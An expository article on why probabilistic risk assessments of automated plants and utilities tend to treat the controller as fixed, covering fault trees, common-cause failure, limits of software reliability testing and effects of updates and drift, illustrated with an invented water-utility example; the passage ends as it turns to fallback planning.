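# Why risk estimates for automated infrastructure can leave out changes in the controller, and what that does to fallback plans

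## How the risk of an automated plant or network is estimated

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some industries call probabilistic safety assessment, estimates how often an engineered system will fail and how much harm the failures will do. An analyst lists the ways the system can fail, gives each a probability or a frequency, and adds them up. The method matured in nuclear power with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and nuclear engineers have written much of the detailed guidance on it. Azarm and Khericha (2020), in *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, looked at civil aviation, the chemical industry, spaceflight and railways for the US nuclear regulator and found processes much like the nuclear one.

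Most of these systems are run by a controller, which automatically senses the state of the plant or network and acts on it. The controller includes software, settings and data as well as electronics. Anyone estimating the risk of a power station or a water network has to account for the controller, and usually treats it as a part that doesn't change and fails at a steady rate, much like a valve. A small worked assessment helps show what this leaves out.

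### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fill a table in which each line is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x. The risk is the whole table,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues against defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. It instead ranks scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

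In their scheme, each scenario in the table is a category. "Pipe break" stands for breaks of every size and kind, and "controller failure" stands for whatever the analyst had in mind when writing it down. They also distinguished frequency from probability. Frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as how many times a year a certain controller stops. Probability is a degree of confidence, which an analyst needs to express doubt about the frequency.

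### A water utility, step by step

All the figures in this example are invented. A utility supplies a town from a tank, pumps keep the tank full, and a controller switches the pumps on and off. If the controller stops, an alarm sounds and a crew runs the pumps by hand.

The analyst begins by listing initiating events, which are disturbances that upset normal running and require a response. A real list would include power cuts, burst mains and broken pumps. This example has only one event, the controller stopping, which happens 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years on average.

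The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram of what can happen next, for each initiating event. This one has a single fork, where manual operation either keeps the town supplied with water (99 times in 100) or fails and leaves it without water (1 time in 100).

The figure of 1 in 100 comes from a fault tree, which traces a failed function back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The tree joins failures with "and" if they must all happen together, and with "or" if any one is enough. Manual operation fails if the staff miss the alarm (probability 0.002) or the crew arrives too late (0.008), which add up to 0.01. These two failures are called basic events because the analyst does not break them down further.

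Next come the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just sufficient for the bad outcome, so that removing any one member prevents it. The town's loss of supply has two:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Losses of supply per year |
|---|---|---|
| Controller stops; staff miss the alarm | 0.1 × 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Controller stops; crew too late | 0.1 × 0.008 | 0.0008 |
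| Total | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |

So the estimate is one loss of supply in a thousand years. (The exact chance of failure is 0.009984, because the crew can only be late for an alarm that somebody noticed, but analysts simply add probabilities this small, which gives 0.01.) Designers also use the list to look first for cut sets with a single member, because that one failure would be enough to cut off the town.

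The controller's failure rate can be estimated from its operating record. If the utility has run it for twenty years and it has stopped twice, the estimate is 0.1 stops a year, but two events are little evidence. The standard 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to about 0.3, which, with the other inputs unchanged, puts the frequency of loss of supply between roughly 0.0002 and 0.003 a year. In a full PRA every input has a range like this, and a computer draws values from all of them at once, many thousands of times, to produce a range for the result.

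In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021) assessed the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency ("I&C" is instrumentation and control). They drew a fault tree for a digital version with four redundant divisions, added software failures to it, and estimated a failure probability of 1.27 in a million, compared with 4.29 in a million for an older analogue version. They then put both probabilities into an event tree with 145 accident sequences. For the class of disturbance the tree covered, the estimated frequency of core damage was 1.07 per million reactor-years with the analogue version and 0.64 with the digital one.

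### Where the controller sits in the model

In the water example, a single entry, "controller stops", represents the whole controller. It is the initiating event of the event tree. An analyst who drew everything as a single fault tree would enter it as a basic event with the same number.

Often the risk model has no separate entry for the controller. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, covers digital controls in its guide *Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control in Nuclear Power Plant Probabilistic Risk* (2012). The guide advises that the ordinary controls that run a plant from day to day should generally not need detailed modelling. Their failures are counted in the frequency of the initiating events. At the water utility, one line, "pumping stops", would cover pump failures, power cuts and controller failures.

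The case for doing so is reasonable. After a reactor shuts down, whether the main feedwater pumps keep running depends mostly on how the plant behaves. A swell in the water level can trip the pumps by itself, and operators take manual control anyway under the emergency procedures, so the reliability of the control electronics matters little. EPRI also expects digital controls to cause fewer disturbances than the analogue ones they replace, so the old frequencies should overestimate the risk until the plant has its own data. This argument holds for familiar disturbances but is weaker for failures that analogue controls never had. The guide does tell analysts to check whether an integrated digital system could start an unusual disturbance that is not on the existing list.

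Analysts examine protection systems, which act after something has gone wrong, more closely. The analyst first models the digital system as a "super-component", a single block with one rough failure probability. As a test, the analyst then raises the failure probabilities of all the supposedly unimportant digital parts together, by a factor of ten to a hundred, and checks whether the plant's total risk changes. If it barely changes, the rough estimates stay. The water utility's controller would fail this test, because ten times as many stops would mean ten times as many losses of supply. Its analyst would have to divide the controller into sensors, processors, communication links and software, and estimate a failure probability for each.

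The pieces usually get constant failure rates too. Under a constant failure rate λ, the chance of at least one failure within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For the utility's controller, that is about 10 per cent in one year and 63 per cent in ten. The formula assumes that the risk of failure next month is the same whether the controller is new, is ten years old, or received new software this morning. In its 2017 guidance on uncertainty in PRA (NUREG-1855), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts such simple models as generally accepted but notes that they may not suit every situation.

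What the controller does while it is running has no entry at all. The analyst takes it to work as specified.

### Why analysts hold the controller fixed

Analysts estimate risk for the design as it stands on a set date, because an estimate has to describe something definite. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the base probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a model of the plant as built and as operated. When the owner proposes a design change, analysts revise the base model and compare the risk before and after. The revision may add new initiating events, failure modes or shared causes of failure. The method can therefore account for a change if someone declares it beforehand and describes its effects correctly.

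Risk estimates can also miss changes in the controller because their data come largely from hardware. *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Rolland and Schneider, 2022) models a digital sequencer, the device that starts a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generator after a power cut and then reconnects the safety equipment in the right order. The model started from the supplier's hardware records. When a component has too little service history, a first estimate can come from a "parts count", which adds up the failure rates of the parts on the circuit board. The total is the same whatever program the board is running. The service records were also ambiguous. If technicians replaced a component and rebooted the system, the reboot may have fixed the problem, so a failure logged as hardware may have been a software failure.

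Software has no wear-out rate to measure. It produces the same outputs whenever it gets the same inputs. According to EPRI's guide, a software failure requires both a fault in the program or its specification and a plant state that activates the fault. The apparent failure rate of software therefore depends partly on how often the plant enters conditions that the designers missed. The guide defines a digital fault as one that exists from the beginning of operation, so a fault that a later update introduces does not fit the definition unless the analyst treats the updated controller as a new system and starts the analysis again.

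*Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues at the reactor supplier AREVA, cites a figure of about 36 per cent for the share of digital control failures introduced by maintenance and updates after installation. The paper rightly concludes that an analyst should consider the whole life of the software, not only its development. Its failure probabilities rest on expert judgement, guided by the international standard IEC 61508, which sorts safety systems into four grades. The target for the top grade is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 failures per demand. The team's early studies assigned the low end of that range to a simple shutdown signal based on one measurement, and double that to a signal based on two. Zhang and colleagues instead derived the software's failure probability from the likelihood of human error during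 development, which they offer as a rough estimate for cases with little test data. Both methods produce a number that largely reflects how well people built the software and the platform under it. If somebody later alters the program, that number stays the same until an analyst revises it.

Finally, analysts screen out what seems too rare or too harmless to matter, because, as the NRC observes, a model of every initiating event and every way a component can fail would be unmanageable. Rolland and Schneider left out components whose failure does not impair the safety function, such as a visual interface for maintenance. That is reasonable if the only concern is the interface failing, which harms nobody. But maintenance is also when people alter controllers, and a model without the maintenance equipment has no obvious place for an alteration that goes wrong. The NRC's table of hazards to consider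 has more than forty entries, including frost, satellite strikes and clams in the water intake, but it does not list altered control software. That would have to go under "internal events", a heading for mechanical, electrical, structural and human failures inside the plant. The NRC does warn that the table may be incomplete.

The same guidance assumes that simplifications generally make an estimate somewhat too high, which is the safe direction. That is plausible when the analyst simplifies an item on the list, for instance by assuming that a pump fails at the worst possible moment, but leaving an item off the list can only make the total too low.

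### Changes that the estimate leaves out

Some changes to a controller are deliberate, while others happen without anyone intervening. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from machine learning on data rather than from written rules, can change in more ways than a conventional one, though most of these changes affect conventional controllers too. Drift is a gradual loss of fit between a controller and its task, caused by changes in the controller, its sensors or its surroundings. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts, each of which may be working as designed.

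| Kind of change | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|
| Deliberate: update | The supplier corrects one fault in the pumping program and introduces another. |
| Deliberate: new setting | An engineer lowers the minimum tank level to save electricity. |
| Deliberate: retraining | The utility refits a learned controller to last year's demand, and last year was wet. |
| Deliberate: supplier's new model version | A supplier replaces the demand-forecasting model that the controller calls over the network. |
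| Learning in service | The controller's own adjustment rule trims the tank reserve after every week without a shortage. |
| Drift with no modification | The level sensor reads slightly higher each month, while new houses push up the morning demand. |
| Emergent behaviour among several controllers | Two zones share a main; each controller starts pumps when pressure falls, which lowers the pressure in the other zone. |

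Deliberate changes are the easiest to include in a PRA because they have a date and usually an owner who could ask for a revised estimate. The supplier's new model version is also a deliberate change, but it is harder to include because another company makes it and the utility may learn of it afterwards or never.

Learning in service and drift make the frozen description inaccurate gradually rather than on a particular day. The utility's figure of 0.1 is the controller's average over the past twenty years, and it can be accurate for those years even while the tank reserve shrinks.

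Emergent behaviour is also hard to represent in the diagrams used in a classical PRA. EPRI describes these trees as static. They represent combinations of failures well, but their "and" and "or" gates express timing and feedback badly. For example, two pumping controllers can keep reacting to the pressure changes each causes for the other, even though neither has failed. Zhang and colleagues, using a distinction from earlier nuclear research, list a digital system's interactions with the physical process it controls and its interactions with other digital equipment among the special challenges of assessing digital controls.

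### Stopping and acting wrongly

The water example counts only failures in which the controller stops. A controller can also keep running and do the wrong thing, and this kind of failure differs from a stop in almost every way that matters to the people responding.

EPRI lists three ways a protection function with a yes-or-no output can fail: it outputs "yes" when the answer is no, outputs "no" when the answer is yes, or produces nothing in time. Only the last is a loss of the controller. Zhang and colleagues use a finer scheme that also suits controllers that act continuously. In it, a control action is unsafe if it is missing when needed, given when not needed, too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it goes on too long or stops too soon. For systems that switch on safety equipment, Azarm and Khericha set a minimum of two failure modes in any PRA, failure to respond and unwanted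 action. They allow that controllers with more functions may need more.

At the utility, the level sensor could stick at "nearly full". The controller would then hold the pumps back, and the tank would empty while the screen showed a healthy reading. The alarm for a stopped controller would not sound, because the controller would still be running. This is a silent failure, in which the output is plausible but wrong and nothing calls the crew. The crew's 99 per cent success rate was estimated on the assumption that they would be called.

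Common safeguards are better at detecting missing outputs than wrong ones. A watchdog timer, for example, is a clock that the controller resets whenever it delivers an output. If no output arrives in time, the timer supplies a default output and alerts the operators. It doesn't detect a wrong output that arrives on time, because any output resets the clock.

A digital controller that carries out several functions can also fail in one while the others work normally. For example, a mistake in the specification of one function can make its output wrong while the machine keeps running. EPRI concludes that reliability is a property of each function, not of the digital system as a whole. A single failure rate for the controller averages over the differences between its functions.

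### Three sorts of uncertainty

The NRC distinguishes randomness from lack of knowledge. Whether the utility's controller stops this year is random, and the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) represents this randomness as a frequency. The NRC divides lack of knowledge into three types.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in the model. With two stops in twenty years, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.3 stops a year, and more years of records would narrow the range.

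Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and no agreement on which is best. For example, an analyst could model the pumping controller's stop rate as constant, or as jumping after each update and then declining. The NRC gives digital instrumentation and control as an example, saying that people do not fully understand how such systems fail. Analysts usually pick one model and test whether another would change the decision.

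Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about what the model omits. Some omissions are known. Analysts at the utility may know that suppliers push updates but may have left them out because they lacked a method or a budget. The NRC gives the effects of ageing and organisational factors as examples of what PRAs typically omit. Analysts can often calculate a pessimistic upper limit for a known omission's effect on risk. The effect of unknown omissions cannot be calculated, so the guidance relies on safety margins, several independent layers of defence and monitoring of the plant's performance.

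The boundaries between the three kinds of uncertainty are loose. A stop rate that rises after updates could be a wrong parameter, a wrong model or a missing cause, depending on how the analyst drew the tree. The classification still matters because analysts handle the three kinds differently. They represent parameter uncertainty formally with probability distributions but, as the NRC acknowledges, typically don't do this for the other two. The range published with an estimate therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about parameters. At the water utility, it would run from 0.0002 to 0.003 losses of supply a year, and it would be just as wide if the supplier updated the controller every week.

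Kaplan and Garrick saw merit in the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They proposed adding a line labelled "other" to the table and giving it a probability like the rest.

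## What probability theory says about causes left out

An analyst who adds Kaplan and Garrick's line labelled "other" has to assign it a probability. That probability has to come from outside the fault tree, because the tree calculates every figure from the listed causes.

### A probability for unlisted causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, take it from the record of similar systems. Their starting point is P_T, the total probability that a system fails from any cause. Part of this is P_K, the probability of failure from known causes, which an ordinary PRA calculates. The rest is P_U, the probability of failure from unknown causes. If known and unknown causes are independent, so that one is no more or less likely when the other occurs, then

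P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U.

The subtraction avoids counting cases with both kinds of cause twice. Solving for the unknown part gives

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

In the water example, the PRA gave 0.001 losses of supply a year. Suppose records from comparable towns show 0.004 a year (another invented figure). P_U is then 0.003 / 0.999, or about 0.003, and three quarters of the risk comes from causes not in the tree. If the records showed less than 0.001, P_U would be negative, a sign that the PRA and the record rest on conflicting assumptions.

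Everett and Dezfuli illustrate the method with ranges rather than single values. Known causes have a mean probability of 0.1 and all causes together a mean of 0.3, which leaves unknown causes with a mean of 0.23, compared with the 0.22 that the means alone would give. They assume the uncertainties about known and unknown causes rise and fall together, as they might if a badly run safety programme made both worse.

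Everett and Dezfuli also define a completeness factor, P_K / P_T, which is the share of the total risk that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) found. Ordinary PRA in effect sets it to 1. They give it a mean of 0.3, roughly in line with NASA's guidance for new systems developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. The factor determines how much a PRA result should change the estimate of total risk. In their example, engineers expect a total risk of 0.3 before they see the PRA, which then comes out at 0.1. If the PRA found about 30 per cent of the risk, the total should be near 0.33, and the updated mean is 0.32. The estimate therefore rises slightly, even though the PRA result is only a third of the total the engineers expected.

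An understated failure probability also lowers every estimate that includes it as a factor. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write expected loss as the probability of system failure, times the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of the harm. If an analyst takes the first term from a PRA that found a quarter of the risk, the expected loss will also be a quarter of what it should be, even if the other two terms are correct.

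### How far the record of similar systems helps

An engineer who has spent a year on a fault tree has reason to distrust a correction that quadruples the risk estimate without explanation. The added term looks arbitrary because the analyst chose the comparison it is based on.

Everett and Dezfuli answer a related complaint, that their method needs too much data. They reply that ordinary PRA needs the same data, and that analysts get around this by making the most optimistic assumption possible, that the list of causes is complete. Leaving out the term for unlisted causes sets it to zero, which is also a guess. They also point out that past failure rates narrow the range of reasonable guesses. The failure probability of launch vehicles has historically fallen no lower than around 1 in 200 per launch, so a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, 1 in 500. A PRA estimate of 1 in 10,000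 for a new rocket would mostly reflect which causes were on the list.

This works for an ordinary pumping controller if many towns have run similar ones for decades. It works less well for a new kind of learned controller. Comparing it with all pumping controllers might give a total of 0.004 losses a year, while comparing it with new control systems in their first years of service might give 0.02. With the PRA still at 0.001, P_U is either 0.003 or 0.019, depending only on which class the analyst chooses. The analyst could also compare it with learned controllers in other industries, but those do different jobs and most have short records.

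Everett and Dezfuli doubt that this is much of an obstacle. They argue that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, and that someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds for suspecting missing causes. The second argument is weak, because the utility's engineers can know that suppliers push updates and that the tree omits them without having any idea how often an update cuts off a town.

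For such cases the paper recommends starting from a prior (a spread of belief held before the evidence comes in) that favours no particular value, and then updating it. If every yearly probability of failure from 0 to 1 is equally credible at the start, the estimate after n years without a failure is 1 / (n + 2). That is one half on the first day and one in seven after five years. It would take 248 years without a failure to reach 0.004, the figure for the ordinary towns. The estimate reflects how little evidence there is, but it is useless for choosing a controller, and in practice people would use expert judgement to narrow it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public decisions about risk, defends this on the grounds that when a choice is unavoidable, imprecise and contested expert estimates are all there is to go on. That argument justifies using the estimates but doesn't make them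 more accurate.

### When the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong

A missing cause is one of several ways for an estimate to go wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat them all together. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed",

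P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

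The extra term matters more when the original estimate is smaller. With the same two guesses, the water utility's estimate would stay at 0.001 a year, because a loss of supply would be no more likely if the argument were flawed. For the digital version of the reactor that Zhang and colleagues assessed, the extra term would more than double the core damage estimate, adding 1 per million reactor-years to the original 0.64. The added term is also larger than the digital version's advantage over the analogue one, which is 0.43 per million. The comparison would still hold if a flaw affected both estimates equally, but not if the flaw were in how the analysts represented software.

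Ord and colleagues divide the flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model error resembles a cause missing from a fault tree. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety argument for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly chance of disaster was below two in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

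When a risk estimate is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it usually raises the probability, because nearly any alternative estimate is higher. For middling probabilities, doubt can as easily lower it. A harder problem is that P(X | ¬A), the probability of the event if the argument is unsound, is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it should be. For P(¬A), the probability that the argument is unsound, they use published scientific papers as a reference class. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Risk assessments of digital controls may be more or less reliable than that, but it would be surprising if they were a thousand times more reliable.

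It helps to get a second estimate that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If independent arguments reach the same conclusion, it keeps some support unless all of them are wrong. A utility could compare its fault tree with the operating records of other towns, which include failures from causes nobody has listed. The comparison won't help with a cause too new to appear in either.

### Two channels and a shared cause

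Designers protect against controller failure by installing several channels, which are parallel copies that can each do the job. If two channels fail independently, each with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Overheating, a bad batch of chips or a shared mistake in the program can make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to include this is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat every channel together, and that the rest are independent. For two channels with failure probability q,

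P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the independent figure, although 95 per cent of each channel's failures have nothing to do with the other channel. Adding more channels soon stops helping:

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
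| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

Critics of the model can fairly question how β is chosen. Rolland and Schneider used the model for their digital sequencer because they had little data on digital components failing together, and they based β on a method in the standard IEC 61508. They found the results too pessimistic for a highly redundant system because, in the model, every shared cause disables every channel. They proposed replacing it with a "shock model", in which a shared cause strikes the whole group but each component has its own chance of surviving. Some shocks then disable two of four channels and leave the others working.

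The shock model is a sensible refinement for heat or vibration, but it helps much less with software. If every channel runs the same faulty program on the same inputs, no channel has a separate chance of surviving. Rolland and Schneider warn that similar inputs arriving at about the same time could cause the whole system to fail through a shared software error.

So β depends on the mix of causes, and that mix can change suddenly. Suppose the utility has two pumping controllers, each with a failure probability of 0.01, and half of that probability comes from a fault in an update that the supplier loaded into both. The probability that both fail is then at least 0.005, fifty times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent. An analyst who chose β = 0.05 before the update would have no reason to notice the change, because each controller on its own could be as reliable as before.

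### Why separately written programs can fail together

An obvious remedy is diversity, in which two teams work apart and each writes its own program. The two programs won't contain the same typing errors. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why they should still be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

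Their argument rests on some inputs being harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. On any one input, two teams working apart do fail independently, so the chance that both programs fail there is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use,

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

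Suppose that 2 per cent of the situations facing the pumping controller are hard, such as a burst main during a power dip. Each team's program has an even chance of failing in these situations and never fails in others. Each program then fails 1 per cent of the time, as in the beta-factor example. Even though neither team copied the other's mistakes, both programs fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, not 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If one program has failed, the situation must be hard, so the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

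Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to teams that work by different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own pattern of hard inputs, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance measures whether the two methods' programs tend to fail on the same inputs. It can be negative. If burst mains caused failures only in one method's programs and sensor faults only in the other's, the pair would never fail together, whereas independent programs sometimes would. This is the strongest theoretical argument for diversity, but it requires methods with different weaknesses. If separate teams trained two controllers on demand data from the same wet year, both would probably perform badly in a drought.

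The theory shows that independence is a poor default assumption, but not how much more often a given pair of programs will fail together than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's experiment, which a later section describes, tested the assumption directly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, accept that diversity improves dependability but call the assumption of independent failure unrealistic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that no experiment could establish independence for extremely reliable systems, because double failures would be so rare that observing enough of them would take as long as testing the complete system.

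### How long a test has to last

Engineers could make up for causes they forgot to list by testing the finished controller, but the difficulty is how long it would have to run without failing.

Take a protection function that acts on demand, such as shutting down a reactor, and let p be the probability that it fails on any one demand. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no worse than p, testers need a run so long that a system that bad would survive it at most 1 time in 100:

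(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, the same reasoning gives about 3 / p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both. At 99 per cent confidence, a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands needs 4,600 failure-free demands, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs 46,000. For a controller that runs continuously, hours replace demands, and a claim of one failure in 100 million hours needs 460 million failure-free hours, or more than 50,000 years.

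In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered an aviation system with a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing ten copies at once would take an average of 114,155 years to produce the first failure, and testing ten thousand would take 114 years.

They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how the rate fell as programmers removed bugs. In one earlier experiment, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All of these figures assume that the failure probability per input stays constant. According to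 the paper, a probability that changed over time would require even more testing.

One fair objection is that a town's water supply doesn't need failure probabilities as low as aviation's. Testing is feasible for targets of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

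Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, are often cited for a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), denies that they set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in ten million demands, while the proposed UK version of a later design, the EPR, needed one in a billion.

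### What an update does to the evidence

The testing formula applies to one program under one pattern of use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, not just a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software no longer performs its critical function. The supplier's operating record would normally contain no examples of the mode, because maintenance doesn't count as normal use. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces the combination, the software will fail there despite its perfect record, even if the inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Testers must also detect every failure, because an unnoticed one would be recorded as a success.

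Drift breaks the condition on inputs, and an update changes the program itself. The water utility would need 4.6 / 0.1 = 46 years without a stop to show with 99 per cent confidence that its controller stops less than 0.1 times a year. If the supplier updates the program every month, the twenty-year record behind the utility's estimate would cover 240 different programs, none of which ran for more than a month. One month without a stop is only enough to show, with the same confidence, that the controller stops less than 55 times a year.

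Engineers don't discard the whole record after every small correction, which would seem excessive. They rely on a further belief that the update did no harm, and they can put a number on it. Suppose they were 99 per cent confident in the old version and are 95 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Their doubts add up to at most 6 per cent, so they can be at least 94 per cent confident in the new version. After ten such updates with no fresh evidence, the guaranteed minimum falls to 49 per cent.

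Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure probability, and assessors can seldom justify one. They may be able to defend only a statement such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this fails less than once in 10,000 demands". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that, in the conservative method, assessors consider every prior that fits their statements and use the least favourable result. Researchers have applied the method to software that replaces an older version and to software that moves to a new environment.

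Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considered an assessor who is certain that the new software is more reliable than the old. They showed that if the assessor uses the old software's reliability as the prior for the new software, the predictions after testing are too optimistic, even though this prior seems cautious.

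An invented example shows how this can happen. The requirement is at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The old program had a 90 per cent chance of being good (1 failure in 10,000) and a 10 per cent chance of being bad (1 in 10). The new program passes 100 test demands. If the same probabilities and failure rates are assumed for the new program, the chance that it is bad falls to about 3 in a million, because a program that fails one demand in ten would almost never pass. But suppose the update improved bad programs to 1 failure in 500 and left good ones unchanged. The new program is at least as reliable in every case, but a bad one now passes the test 82 per cent of the time, because it fails too rarely for a short test to catch. The chance that the new program misses the requirement is still about 8 per cent.

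*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment, unless an assessor uses an extended version of the method. Significant updates include further training and a changed decision threshold. The extended versions let an assessor use evidence from before a change to support claims about afterwards, but the assessor must also supply, for example, a justified belief that the change was an improvement or some prior confidence that the software has no faults. Neither is easy to defend for a controller just retrained on new data.

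Even between updates, a long clean record can be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Salako and Muhammad studied an assessor who has some doubt that successive tests are independent. In their example, worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because unreliable software can succeed many times in a row while conditions stay easy. A learned pumping controller that has only run in mild years could have such a record.

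Missing detail about failures also matters. The software in the study could fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, and some logs record only that it failed. In one case, after a single failure, an analysis that ignored this distinction required about a thousandth as much further failure-free operation to restore 95 per cent confidence as an analysis that accounted for it. Under weaker starting assumptions, no finite amount of further failure-free operation restored that confidence.

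Operators can partly address these limits by releasing a new version in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a few vehicles run the new software first and the operator enlarges the fleet as failure-free experience builds up. A supplier with pumping controllers in two hundred towns could do the same. A utility with one tank can't, and it can use other towns' records only to the extent that their demand, pipes and sensors resemble its own.

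## How the omission carries over into the fallback plan

A fallback is whatever keeps a system safe or running when its controller is out of action. It may be an earlier version of the software, a simpler controller, manual operation or a safe shutdown. Planners decide how much fallback to provide based on how often and for how long they will need it, how much warning they will get and what equipment will still work. They take most of this information from the risk estimate.

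At the water utility, the estimate is one stoppage every ten years. Suppose the tank holds six hours' supply and a technician takes about a day to repair the controller (invented figures, like the others in this example). A sensible plan would then be to have one crew that can reach the pumps within six hours, with enough people to cover a day of shifts.

US law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and then write an emergency response plan that incorporates the findings, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Risk and Resilience Assessment and Emergency Response Plan Requirements* (2019). The assessment must include automated systems, but the hazards named are malevolent acts and natural hazards. A supplier's faulty update is neither, so a utility could read the requirement as not covering it.

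### A fallback sized by calculation

The nuclear industry has a well-documented case. In a station blackout, a plant loses both grid power and its own emergency generators. A 1988 US rule requires every plant to keep its reactor core cool through a blackout of a set length. *Loss of all alternating current power*, the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, bases that length on four factors: how many spare generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often grid power is likely to fail, and how long it will probably take to restore.

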